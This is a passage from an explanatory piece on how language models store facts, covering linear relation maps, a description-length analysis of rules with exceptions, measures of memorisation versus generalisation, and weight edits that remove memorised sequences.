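Hernandez and colleagues also showed that a model can hold a fact that it doesn't output. They repeated falsehoods in the prompt, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", until the model said "Oslo" too. In 71 percent of such cases, the correct answer was among the top three that the linear map produced from the subject's activations.

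Rohweder and colleagues studied why a linear map works for some relations and not others. In a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, a map for capital cities agreed with the model 87.5 percent of the time, while one for people's fathers agreed 7.5 percent of the time. The researchers also built a tool that estimates what the model is likely to produce about a subject after the neutral words "is known for". Although this tool used no information about the relation, the higher it ranked the model's answers, the better the linear map for that relation tended to work, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. A linear map therefore seems to work best when the activations for the subject already carry the answer prominently.

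Some high scores reflect easy questions. A map from first names to genders has only two possible answers. The test compared only the first token of each answer, and for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they had studied began with "University". By contrast, in the relations for fathers, mothers and chief executives, nearly every subject has a different answer.

### Rules with exceptions

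Someone who favours short rules can reply that few real facts are as patternless as birthdays. A surname is some evidence of a person's nationality, and most English nouns form their plural with "s". In such cases, a rule with a list of exceptions can be much shorter than a list of every fact.

Suppose that 1,000 people each come from one of 16 countries. A plain list takes 4 bits per person. A rule based on the endings of surnames takes 300 bits to state and is right for 80 percent of the people. The description also has to show which people are exceptions, which takes about 0.72 bits per person when a fifth of them are. Each exception then needs one of the 15 other countries, or about 3.9 bits, which averages 0.78 bits over everyone. If the rule works equally well for a larger population, the costs are as follows:

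| Bits needed for | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 4,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Rule | 300 | 300 |
| Which people are exceptions | 720 | 720,000 |
| Countries of the exceptions | 780 | 780,000 |
| Rule with exceptions, total | 1,800 | 1,500,300 |

The rule shortens the description considerably, from 4 bits per person to about 1.5. But the list of exceptions still grows with the number of people, and for a million people the rule itself makes up a negligible part of the description. A better rule would reduce the bits per person further, but not to zero unless it left no exceptions.

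One fact can also help predict another. Each invented person's employer determined the city where they worked, so 263 entries, one for each employer, were enough to specify the cities of any number of people. Even if two kinds of fact are only correlated, a network can store them together in less space than it would need to store them separately.

Google DeepMind's team uses the term "memorisation with rules of thumb" for tasks where a rule gets some of the facts right and the exceptions must be memorised. They expect researchers to find meaningful steps in how a network handles the part that follows the rule, but not in how it handles exceptions such as the plural "children". Their own example, recalling which sport an athlete plays, was not pure memorisation, because a probe could guess the sport from the surname alone better than chance. They ignored this because the model was far more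 accurate than they thought such hints could make it. An explanation of such a network would combine a rule for guessing sports from surnames with a list of the correct sports for athletes the rule gets wrong.

### Whether memory and general computation separate

When a network mixes a rule with a list of stored facts, it is difficult to find where one stops and the other begins, because the same answer can come from either. A model asked for 2¹⁰⁰ may give the correct 31 digits because it has memorised them or because it can multiply.

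Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from generalisation by comparing a trained model with a reference model that has learned from much more text. If the trained model describes a passage in fewer bits than the reference does, they count the difference as memorisation of that passage. They count what the model has learned about text in general as generalisation.

In one study, models trained on small amounts of real text mostly memorised it. They began to predict new text better only when the training data exceeded their capacity. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every passage has to store what the passages share. They also gave models trained on large datasets without duplicates the first half of a passage. The models completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so general patterns in language could account for the successes. These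 measurements show how much a model memorises but not which of its parameters store the memorised text.

It is less clear where models store facts. Researchers often treat the layers of ordinary units as a model's memory, and the DeepMind team found the athletes' sports there. But when Allen-Zhu and Li removed all such layers before training, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations of each fact, so attention layers can evidently store facts too. With 100 presentations, removing the layers of ordinary units reduced capacity by more than a third, so those layers may help models learn facts quickly.

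Editing a model offers a more direct test. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) shows how a language model and three altered versions of it continue the same passages. One passage is a list of numbers that rises in tens from 037 to 147. The original model continues to 197, then restarts at 008, followed by 018 and 028. One altered version also continues to 197 but restarts at 009, followed by 019 and 029, so it still counts in tens but no longer reproduces the original list. Another version completes some passages with new but fluent sentences, while a third repeats the word "measure" over and over. A few samples can't show how often an edit removes only what a model has memorised, but the number list shows that a model can lose a stored detail and keep the rule around it.
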